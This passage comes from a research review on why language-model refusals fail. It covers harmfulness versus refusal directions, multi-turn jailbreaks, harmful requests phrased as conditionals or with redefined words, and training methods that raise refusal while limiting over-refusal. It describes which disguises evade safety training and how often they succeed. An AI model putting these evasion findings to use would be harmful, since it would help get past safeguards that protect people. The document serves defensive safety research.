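They compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last added token. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for refused harmful instructions. At the last added token, they resembled those for accepted harmless instructions. Wrongly refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. The hidden states thus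 seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, whether the model would refuse.

This comparison is correlational, so Zhao and colleagues added a causal test. They computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the hidden states for a harmless request could make a model refuse, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different functions. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

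For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues reported that adding the refusal direction also produced "No", although nothing had made the request less harmful. The refusal direction apparently makes refusal words more likely, even when "No" answers a question rather than refusing a request. Zhao and colleagues accepted that this effect may be shallower than a decision to decline.

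The harmfulness signal also remained in many cases where refusal failed. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector, which correctly classified 75 percent of the persuasive prompts that had led Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions left the signal largely unchanged.

All of these were single messages, and most stated the harm plainly. The harmfulness direction also varied more across categories of harm than the refusal direction did. If the harmfulness direction differs by subject even among openly harmful requests, a direction computed from such requests may be a poor measure of harm that depends on context.

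### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3 and Llama

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, refusal may depend on only some of what a model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026), using OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. Reblitz-Richardson copied internal activity from one request's run into the other's, just before the reply, and measured the effect on the model's refusal signal and on a second signal that distinguished hidden states that came before a moral approval from those before a disapproval.

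Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activity that lay along *k* directions associated with moral content, and computed

*R*(*k*) = (change in the signal after copying *k* directions) ÷ (change after copying everything).

If refusal depended on the same moral information as judgment, *R*(*k*) should rise for both signals as *k* grows.

| Directions copied (*k*) | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
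|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgment kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harmfulness signal and on other factors outside the moral directions. It seems to depend little on the wider moral information that affects judgment.

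This evidence is causal, but it has limits. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on refusal at *k* = 16 runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the 0.66 measured for judgment, but a direct estimate of the difference between the two signals has an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the difference could be zero. The experiment also measured internal signals rather than replies. In a separate test where the user's intent became steadily worse, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of the worst requests.

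In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore draws on much broader moral content. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, whereas doing the same to OLMo-3 lowered its accuracy by only 2 points. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two and were inconclusive. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that refusal depends mainly on harmfulness is only correlational.

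Reblitz-Richardson also found limits to the causal test by Zhao and colleagues. Adding a harmfulness direction changed 33 percent of the answers about harm in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In a repeat of the Llama test with a fixed vector length and random vectors for comparison, the harmfulness direction changed none of the answers. Causal evidence from several models supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and the procedure.

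Because the developers of OLMo-3 released versions from many stages of training, Reblitz-Richardson could trace when the directions formed. The moral directions formed during pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was 0.155, about twice what a comparable random direction would give. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether their direction for alarming words came from safety tuning or pretraining, and the OLMo-3 result covers only the refusal direction in that model. The result is compatible with the literal-coverage explanation, since training after pretraining could determine which of the model's existing representations affect refusal.

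### Harm signals in longer conversations

Unlike these experiments, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied harm spread over several turns. Using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Husieva and Alvarez compared automatically generated conversations in which the user pursued a harmful goal to ones about harmless goals. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a higher value along a harmfulness direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

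Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the models' middle and later layers. The hidden states separated the two best when the input contained the full conversation. The separation was generally weaker when the input contained only the latest user message, so the earlier turns contributed to the harm signal. A model would need this kind of contextual information for the lamp question.

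The harm signal was only weakly aligned with the signal for whether the conversation would end in a harmful answer. Husieva and Alvarez used this outcome signal as a proxy for refusal, but it is an imperfect one because they labelled each conversation by its final answer, which grouped confused or useless replies with refusals. They note that their evidence about the link between harm and refusal is correlational, because they did not change any hidden states.

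Part of the harm signal may reflect style. The same automated methods produced both groups, but the harmful conversations were attempts to get around refusals and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so they may have differed in more than their goals. Directions computed from different methods' conversations had low to moderate similarity, and some worked poorly on conversations from another method. Later messages may also have been more openly harmful. Pairing harmful and harmless conversations that end with the same message would remove this last difference, and writing the harmless conversations in the same style as the harmful ones would reduce the others.

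Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied five conversations that each ended with a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B. They kept the final answer fixed and varied how many preceding turns the model received. A classifier used the hidden state of each token in the answer to label it harmful or harmless. The share of tokens labelled harmful fell as the number of turns increased, and in most of the conversations adding one earlier exchange caused a sharp drop.

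The two findings are compatible because Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages, while Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer. A model could represent the user's goal as harmful and still represent its own answer as an ordinary continuation of the conversation.

The comparisons also differed. Suppose harmless single messages average 2 on some scale of harm and harmful ones average 8. A classifier trained on them might put its boundary at 5. If a long conversation lowers both averages by 4, to −2 and 4, they are as far apart as before, so harmful and harmless conversations are still easy to distinguish, but the classifier now labels both as harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with a single user message. It classified new examples of that kind with more than 99 percent accuracy, but that doesn't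 show where the boundary should lie in a conversation.

A model's own refusals might fail in the same way as the classifier if safety tuning fitted them to single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in a version of Llama-3-8B with additional training against harmful answers. Its developers reported that unseen single-message attacks succeeded 3.8 percent of the time on average, but in Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated multi-turn tests, 54.2 percent of attacks succeeded. These figures support the idea only loosely, because they come from different tests and a successful attack need not involve a context-dependent request.

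### Training harmfulness and refusal together

If refusal fails because the model's refusal signal is poorly connected to its harmfulness signal, strengthening the connection should help. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *HARC*. They first measured both signals for three kinds of disguised request. One raised only the harmfulness signal, one raised only the refusal signal, and one left both near the level of harmless prompts. The models answered all three kinds, so a raised refusal signal evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

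For two of the three kinds, a clear harmfulness signal appeared in the first 32 tokens of the harmful answer. In one of these, the signal was missing when the model read the request. Chua and colleagues suggest that it came too late to change the reply. Their requests did not follow many earlier turns, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' did, so the signal may fade only when earlier turns have led up to the answer.

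For each harmful example, their training method adds the penalty

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ are the cosines of the hidden states with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is a target value. The penalty disappears once both signals reach *m*. Harmless examples incur a penalty when either signal is above zero. The method applies these penalties to the user's message and to the start of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals and to keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the originals.

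Chua and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on the same examples. In the table, harmful compliance is the share of disguised harmful requests that a judge found the model complied with, averaged over four kinds of disguise. The next column shows the share for the kind of disguise that had left both signals low, and the last shows over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

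| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Disguise with both signals low | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none added | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none added | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

HARC did better than ordinary training on every measure, and over-refusal fell. It helped least with the disguise that had produced almost no harmfulness signal, as expected, because HARC amplifies existing signals and, according to Chua and colleagues, does not create the signal from scratch.

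The experiment changed the models' training, so it is causal evidence that the whole method works, but weaker evidence that a poor connection between the signals was the original problem. The formula raises each signal separately, with no term linking them, so the improvement could come from better recognition of harm or from a stronger tendency to refuse harmful prompts. Ordinary training also lacked the component that preserves replies to harmless prompts, which could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

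In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly observed that the direction for judging an input safe is nearly at right angles to the direction for deciding to answer it. They calculated changes to the model's weights that align the two. Both methods assume that the model already has a usable signal for harm, which is in doubt when harm depends on context.

### Late meaning, mixed meaning or a weak connection

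The measurements suggest three ways a model could understand the lamp question and still answer it. The new meaning could form too late to affect refusal. It could form in time but remain mixed with the old meaning. Or the harmfulness signal could be strong but have little effect on refusal.

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that a word's new, harmful meaning appeared in later layers than the one most closely tied to refusal. The grid and ring experiments showed a similar order with harmless words. If refusal is determined at layer 12 and "lamp" comes to mean "door" only at layer 20, the new meaning can affect the answer but not whether the model refuses.

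If the meaning forms only in later layers, that would also help explain why written reasoning makes such a difference in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. While a model processes its input, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and cannot move back. But if the model writes "the lamp is the door" before it answers, the word "door" becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers, starting from the first. This explanation is plausible, but writing the meaning down could also help by making a mixed meaning clearer or strengthening a weak connection.

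One of Reblitz-Richardson's causal results complicates the idea that harmful meaning must emerge by a fixed layer to affect refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content at layer 16 no longer lowered the refusal signal, but adding it there still raised the signal. A harmful meaning that emerged at layer 16 might therefore still lead to a refusal. More generally, the layer where researchers can change refusal most easily need not be the last layer where new information can affect it.

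The scrambled weekdays are the best example of a mixed meaning, because the old order dominated the hidden states while the model followed the new one. Similarly, "lamp" might carry enough of the meaning "door" for the model to explain how to open the door, but enough of its ordinary meaning to keep the harmfulness signal below the level that triggers a refusal. If so, refusals should become more common as the context makes the new meaning clearer. But the weekday experiment did not involve harm, so it does not show that a mixed meaning ever prevents a refusal.

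The explanation with the most causal support is that a model's judgment of harm is only weakly connected to refusal. Zhao and colleagues changed judgments of harm and refusals through different directions, and the experiment on OLMo-3 changed moral judgment much more than refusal. But these tests used requests whose harm was evident from a single message. Husieva and Alvarez extend the idea to conversations, though only with correlational evidence. The result for Llama also suggests that the strength of the connection differs between models, so one explanation may not fit them all.

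Safety training on literal examples could cause any of the three problems. In these examples, the harmful word has its ordinary meaning from the first layer, with no competing meaning. A model could learn to refuse them with a mechanism that depends on early layers, requires a strong and unmixed signal, or responds to only part of what the model represents about harm. These problems could also have other causes, such as the number of layers the model needs to work out a new meaning.

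### An experiment that would separate them

A suitable experiment would use the matched lamp conversations, in which "lamp" means either the forbidden door or the permitted window. Researchers would select cases in which the model explained how to open the door, and confirm that it refuses a literal version in which the final question says "door". Then they would make three changes to the hidden states, one at a time.

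| Change | If the meaning is late | If the meaning is mixed | If the connection is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the new meaning of "lamp" from a later layer into an earlier one | More refusals | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the ordinary meaning of "lamp" where both meanings are present | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| Raise the harmfulness signal to its level in the literal version, in the layers where refusal forms | More refusals | More refusals | Little change |

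A real model may have several of these problems at once, in which case no single change would restore all the refusals. Several checks would make the results easier to trust. Random vectors of the same length should have little effect. Adding the refusal direction should produce refusals in every case; if it doesn't, the intervention method isn't working. The changes to the meaning of "lamp" should not cause refusals when the word means the permitted window, since such refusals would suggest that any disturbance to a redefined word makes the model more likely to refuse.

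Copying information between layers is the most delicate step, because different layers do not represent the same information identically. A harmfulness direction computed only from literal requests also might not measure harm that depends on context. Researchers could instead compute it from matched pairs with other redefined words, and only then test it on "lamp".

OLMo-3 has public versions from before and after safety tuning, so researchers could see whether a late, mixed or poorly connected signal was already present after pretraining. But it refuses so few requests that changes in its behaviour would be hard to detect. Llama-3.1-8B refuses more often, which makes it better for measuring the effect of each intervention. However, it lacks the same public record of intermediate training stages.

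## Training experiments and what safety data contains

To test whether training data causes a refusal failure, researchers have to change the data and nothing else in the training. Several groups have done this by varying grammar, the harmless content of harmful requests and the wording of refusals. Others have added whole conversations to safety training, or kept literal examples and changed how the model learns from them.

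### Refusal across eight grammatical forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues made the most complete attempt to trace a failure of refusal back to the data. They took 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects. They then had a language model rewrite each command in seven other grammatical forms, including a statement, a conditional and questions in several tenses, without changing its meaning.

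They then tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt and counted an attack as successful if a classifier labelled at least one reply as both compliant and harmful. In every model, this success rate, ASR@10, was highest for the conditional form. It exceeded the rate for commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the gap was wider in the larger model.

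Ten attempts can make rare failures look common. If each reply has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, then

ASR@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

so a model that fails one time in ten scores 65 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers studied more closely, the worst-case rise was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 points with a single reply.

Klerings and colleagues tested whether the models failed to recognise harm in unfamiliar grammar. They trained probes on the hidden states for commands and tested them on the other forms. The probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about 70 percent of the time in every form, while attack success varied widely, so a lost harm signal is unlikely to be the cause. But 70 percent is only modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and such a probe could miss a smaller change in the signal.

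The researchers also looked for a cause inside Gemma-2-2B. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many separate features, they found a feature at layer 5 that was more active for commands. The model had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms, but it refused all of them when the researchers amplified this feature. Amplifying random features produced refusals in 18 percent of cases on average. Weakening the feature in harmful commands had less effect. It ended the refusal in 23 of 100 cases, and the model gave a harmful reply in only 8.

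A command-like form evidently helps trigger refusal in this model, but it isn't sufficient. Three larger models almost never refused everyday commands. The intervention is also imprecise, because amplifying the feature made Gemma refuse roughly half or more of the harmless but sensitive requests it had previously answered. The feature may represent something broader than grammar.

### How common commands are in the data

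Klerings and colleagues examined the public post-training data of three model families and classified the last sentence of each user prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81 to 87 percent of prompts across OLMo-3's three training stages, 60 to 82 percent across Tulu-3's three stages, and 59 and 81 percent in Apertus's two stages.

These percentages cover all the post-training data, most of which is unrelated to safety. In the safety examples for OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, commands and questions are more evenly balanced, yet both families still refuse less reliably when a harmful request isn't a command. The researchers suggest that the imbalance in the other data outweighs the balance in the safety examples. If so, developers can't tell from the safety examples alone whether a form is well covered. The audit also didn't count conditionals, the form that models refuse least reliably,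 so it doesn't show how rare they are.

### Retraining with varied safety examples

To test whether the data causes the problem, Klerings and colleagues tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had not yet learned to refuse. They used a tenth of Tulu-3's instruction data and cut the share of safety examples from 10 percent to 1 percent to limit over-refusal. They trained one version without safety examples, one with safety examples worded as commands, and one with the same kind of examples in varied grammatical forms. The table shows ASR@10 in percent.

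| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety examples worded as commands also reduced successful attacks worded in other forms, but unevenly. Compared with no safety examples, they lowered attack success by 27 to 36 points for questions and by only 5 for conditionals. The varied examples lowered attack success to 13 percent or less for every form except commands. General caution doesn't explain this drop, because the model trained on the varied examples became less safe on commands.

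The version trained without safety examples gave harmful answers to 90 percent of conditionals but only 38 percent of commands. Much of the gap must therefore come from something other than the safety examples, perhaps pretraining or the ordinary instruction data. The experiment shows that varied safety examples can nearly remove the weakness on conditionals, but not that their absence created all of it.

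The rate on commands rose from 0 to 23 percent because the varied set contained fewer safety examples worded as commands, while the rest of the training data, still mostly commands, taught the model to carry them out. Across all eight forms, the worst case fell from 85 to 23 percent. Klerings and colleagues describe it as falling from 85 to 8 percent, but both of those figures are for conditionals.

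Which model is safer depends on how people word their harmful requests. If a share *q* of the requests are commands and the rest are conditionals, attacks succeed 85(1 − *q*) percent of the time against the model trained on commands, and 23*q* + 8(1 − *q*) percent of the time against the model trained on varied examples. These rates are equal at *q* = 0.77, so the varied examples would make the model less safe if more than about three quarters of the requests were commands. Adding paraphrases while keeping all the original commands might avoid this trade-off, and the researchers say that it may weaken with more training data.

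The experiment was small, using one model with 8 billion parameters, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and 100 harmful prompts in each form. General abilities such as arithmetic and following instructions barely changed, but the comparison of the retrained models doesn't include over-refusal.

The experiment demonstrates a gap in grammatical coverage. Extending that result to meanings set by context is an inference that calls for caution, because grammar is visible in the message itself. A model can learn to refuse harmful conditionals by adding one more pattern to those it already refuses. "How do I open the lamp?" has no such pattern, since the same words are harmful after one conversation and harmless after another. To handle it, a model would have to learn to use the earlier turns, which may take more than a few rewritten examples.

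### Harmless parts of harmful examples

Training data can also teach a model to refuse harmless content that appears alongside harmful requests. Suppose a user in a safety example asks for help drawing a map of a castle and breaking through its forbidden door. The refusal is meant for the break-in, but training makes refusal more likely for the whole message, including the map.

Xue, Qi and colleagues, in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far this goes. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest, then confirmed that GPT-4o would answer what remained. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose refusals someone had removed, using the objective

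*L* = *αL*ₕ + (1 − *α*)*L*ᵦ,

where *L*ₕ is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, *L*ᵦ is the loss on harmless requests paired with answers, and *α* sets the balance.

Before this training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the harmless remainders. With *α* = 1, it refused all of them, but this result is hard to interpret because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. With *α* = 0.2, which gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones, the model still refused 71.4 percent. When GPT-4o rewrote the remainders so loosely that they lost much of their original content, the refusal rate was lower but still 45.4 percent. Resemblance to the harmful examples therefore mattered.

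The remedy was to add the remainders, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary user requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
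| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |

The model trained on general examples refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between requests and is a weak baseline. The matched examples kept their advantage when the researchers used reinforcement learning, where neither version refused any mathematics problems. The matched examples reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 98.5 to 57.1 percent, but also raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse from 8.2 to 25.3 percent. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded in other ways.

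The matched examples work because they separate two things that always appeared together in the original data. *Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation for Controlled LLM Safety Refusal* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of requests that mention the same event or institution, where one asks the model to explain it and the other to argue for it. Adding such pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless requests, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high. Some of the generated examples use a word like "shoot" in a harmless setting, such as competitive games. The lamp question needs the reverse, an innocent word in a setting that makes it harmful.

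### Reasons instead of stock refusals

These experiments changed the requests, but Kim and Kim changed only the replies. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and rewrote the replies to the harmful requests in several ways. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3.1-8B then answered two sets of harmful requests and the harmless questions from XSTest.

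| Reply to harmful training requests | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2 | 2 | 39 |
| Stock refusal alone | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then a reason | 2 | 2 | 55 |
| Reason alone | 2 | 6 | 71 |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4 | 5 | 80 |

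A friendly opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as a stock refusal, so the repetition seems to matter as well as the wording. A model can learn to begin with the same words whenever a request looks alarming, without working out what is wrong with it. A reason has to change with the request, particularly if it names the action, so the model gets more practice in connecting its reply to the content.

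The gain came with a small loss of safety. On MaliciousInstruct, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2 to 6 percent for Llama and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral-7B. On four tests with disguised harmful requests, the average was almost the same with reasons alone (20 percent) as with a stock refusal added (21 percent).

In the keyword experiment by Kim and Kim, adding the stock refusal only to replies about "shoot" lowered the model's answer rate on harmless "shoot" questions from 88 to 72 percent. The rate stayed at 88 percent or above when the refusal was added for any other keyword instead. The effect was less specific for "money". The answer rate on harmless "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the keyword, but it also fell to 42 percent with each of the other four keywords. With 50 questions per keyword, some of the smaller differences amount to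 only a few questions.

Varying the refusals is an easier change for developers. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety training set with replies chosen at random from 20 stock refusals to prevent overfitting to any single one. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such variety helps, but less than removing the stock sentence.

These improvements are all on harmless requests that sound harmful. Kim and Kim's reasons explain requests whose harm is in plain words. Training on them might also help a model with the lamp question, because it practises naming what is wrong, but it gets no practice in finding a harmful meaning that the message doesn't state.

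Training on principles would take this approach further. A principle such as "nobody may help open the forbidden door" applies to every way of asking, including those not in the examples. Klerings and colleagues recommend teaching refusal earlier in training or grounding it in explicit values, citing *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by Li, Wichers and colleagues as work in this direction. A principle still can't help a model that fails to connect "lamp" with the door. Yuan and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the user's message to the model's output because they argue that refusal training teaches when to refuse and neglects what makes an answer unsafe. An output-based reward could penalise instructions for opening the "lamp", but only if the scoring system reads the earlier conversation.

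### The same disguises on harmful and harmless requests

A common way to broaden safety data is to rewrite harmful requests in disguised forms and train the model to refuse them. *WildJailbreak*, the 2024 collection described earlier, is an early large example. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports extracting about 105,000 uses of evasive tactics from 16,854 prompts real users had sent to chatbots, and grouping them into 5,688 types. The prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with about 2 per prompt in three older public safety datasets.

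Training on plain requests improved safety on disguised ones, and vice versa, but training on both worked best. Some of the tactics used to disguise requests rely on context, but all of them come from conversations with a single user message. The resulting prompts could include a redefined word, but none contain a word that the user redefined several turns earlier.

Public collections of harmful requests can also be narrower than their size suggests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly alarming phrases, and that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's entries are near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Both collections are test sets, but researchers also train on AdvBench.

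Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, suspected that a model trained to refuse disguised harmful requests would start to refuse disguised requests even when they were harmless. So they applied the same seven kinds of disguise to 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. In some versions the target reply first restated the request without its disguise, then refused or answered. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages. The first column of results averages five kinds of rewritten harmful request.

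| Training data | Rewritten harmful requests refused | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7 | 65.6 |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8 | 72.7 |
| With disguised harmless requests | 43.6 | 76.0 |
| With plain harmless requests and restatement | 47.5 | 52.9 |
| With disguised harmless requests and restatement | 63.6 | 69.7 |

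Disguising the harmless requests did little unless the model also had to restate the request. All five versions refused at least 98 percent of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, so a test with only such requests would have shown almost no difference between them. Small differences in the table deserve caution, because changing only the ratio of harmless to harmful examples from 1.5 to 2 lowered the score for rewritten harmful requests from 60.3 to 48.0 percent.

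Over-refusal remained high in every version. To reduce it, Wu, Tong and colleagues grouped all the disguised versions of one request and gave each version a score *s*, positive if the model leaned towards refusing and negative if it leaned towards answering. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = variance of *s* within the group + *γ* × max(0, *m* − mean of *s*).

This is the penalty for a harmful request. For a harmless one, the sign of the mean is reversed. Suppose three versions of a harmful request score 6, 4 and −1, and the target *m* is 5. The variance is 8.7 and the mean is 3, which is 2 below the target. The model can lower the penalty by treating the three versions alike and by refusing them all more firmly.

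With both parts of the penalty, the model refused 46.7 percent of the rewritten harmful requests and 17.4 percent of the harmless ones, fewer than before any training. With the variance term alone, it refused 74.5 percent of the harmless requests, and with the other term alone, 48.7 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised refusals of harmful requests from 30.5 to 42.2 percent, but over-refusal also rose, from 30.9 to 38.9 percent.

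The method also worked against 15 kinds of attack not in the training data. Averaged over three models, these attacks succeeded 47.2 percent of the time before training and 12.4 percent afterwards. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a model learns to state the user's underlying intent before it replies.

Once the model has restated a disguised request plainly, its safety training on literal requests applies. Yu and colleagues' instruction to rewrite the last question had the same purpose, but in their experiments a plain reminder to be safe worked just as well. Here restatement was part of the training, and without it the disguised harmless examples helped little. But each disguised message contains the whole request, so these examples never require the model to bring in a meaning from an earlier turn, as it would have to do to restate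 "How do I open the lamp?"

### Safety training on conversations

Some safety training sets do include earlier turns of a conversation. According to *X-Boundary* (2025), SafeMTData pairs harmful multi-turn queries with refusals, and its users mix one part of it with two parts ordinary instruction data. MINT-Safe, the training set in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, contains 11,270 dialogues with several images each and 500 refusals of single requests about images.

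Training a model on safety conversations can make multi-turn attacks much less successful. *X-Teaming* (2025) reports that its automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 80.5 percent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained on general data alone, 49.1 percent with SafeMTData added, and 22.6 percent with 14,000 of the project's own safety conversations.

What the models learned is less clear. The attack used to test them came from the same project as the most successful training data, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its style. Harmful conversations also differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides the meaning of the last message. The user keeps returning to one subject, the questions become more specific, and alarming words accumulate. If the harmless conversations come from a general collection, a model can learn to refuse based on any of these signs. Wu, Tong and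 colleagues found the same problem with disguises in individual messages.

Harmless conversations that follow the same course would make those signs useless. In the text adventure, one player could ask about the forbidden door for four turns, another could ask about the permitted window for four turns, and both could end with the same question. A model would then have to learn what the question refers to.

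### The same literal examples with a different objective

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a result that counts against the assumption behind adding conversations to training data, which is that literal examples can't teach enough. They trained models on 400 harmful single-message requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, and used no conversations. They then ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack and counted an attack as successful if a judge found harm in any turn. The table shows the average success rate in percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the safe reply over the unsafe one.

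| Model | Before training | Supervised training | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 27.3 |

The standard methods hardly improved multi-turn safety, as the literal-coverage explanation predicts, but TRACE cut attack success by about half with the same examples. What a model learns from literal examples evidently depends on the training method as well as the examples' content.

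TRACE changes how much each word of the safe reply counts in training. For the token at position *j*, it computes

*r*ⱼ = log *P*(token | original model) − log *P*(token | model without refusal),

where the second model is a copy from which researchers have removed the refusal direction. A high *r*ⱼ marks a word that is typical of refusing. The method then adds a share of the later values to the earlier ones:

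*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *λG*ⱼ₊₁.

Suppose the words "I", "cannot" and "help" have *r* values of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4, with *λ* = 0.5. Their *G* values are 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. "I" now counts for much more because it begins a refusal. A second part of the method makes the model less likely to use the words of the unsafe reply and possible substitutes for them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, setting *λ* to 0, so that each word counted only for itself, raised attack success from 27.1 to 43.6 percent. Setting it to 0.9 also raised attack success, to 40.3 percent. Removing the method's safe-reply component raised it to 50.4 percent.

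Greater caution explains part of the improvement. Llama refused 5.5 percent of XSTest's harmless questions before training and 17.2 percent afterwards. With a different setting, it refused 12.2 percent, close to a rival method's 11.8 percent. With that setting, the attacks succeeded 31.3 percent of the time against TRACE and 59.3 percent against the rival, so most of the gain remains when over-refusal is nearly equal.

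Li and colleagues also worked out when safety on literal requests should carry over to conversations. They first proved a formal relative of the two-rules argument, in which two models fit the same single-message examples equally well although one is unsafe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. They then derived an upper limit on the unsafe behaviour *R* that a trained model shows over a conversation:

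*R* ≤ [1 − *ρ*(1 − exp(2*ε* − *Δ*))] × *B* + *L*.

*B* is the original model's tendency to produce unsafe words in the same conversations. *ρ* is the share of that tendency for which the training data contains a request with the same harmful intent. *Δ* measures how much training suppressed unsafe words for those requests. *ε* measures how differently the model behaves when the same intent appears in a conversation. *L* is any unsafe behaviour that training added elsewhere.

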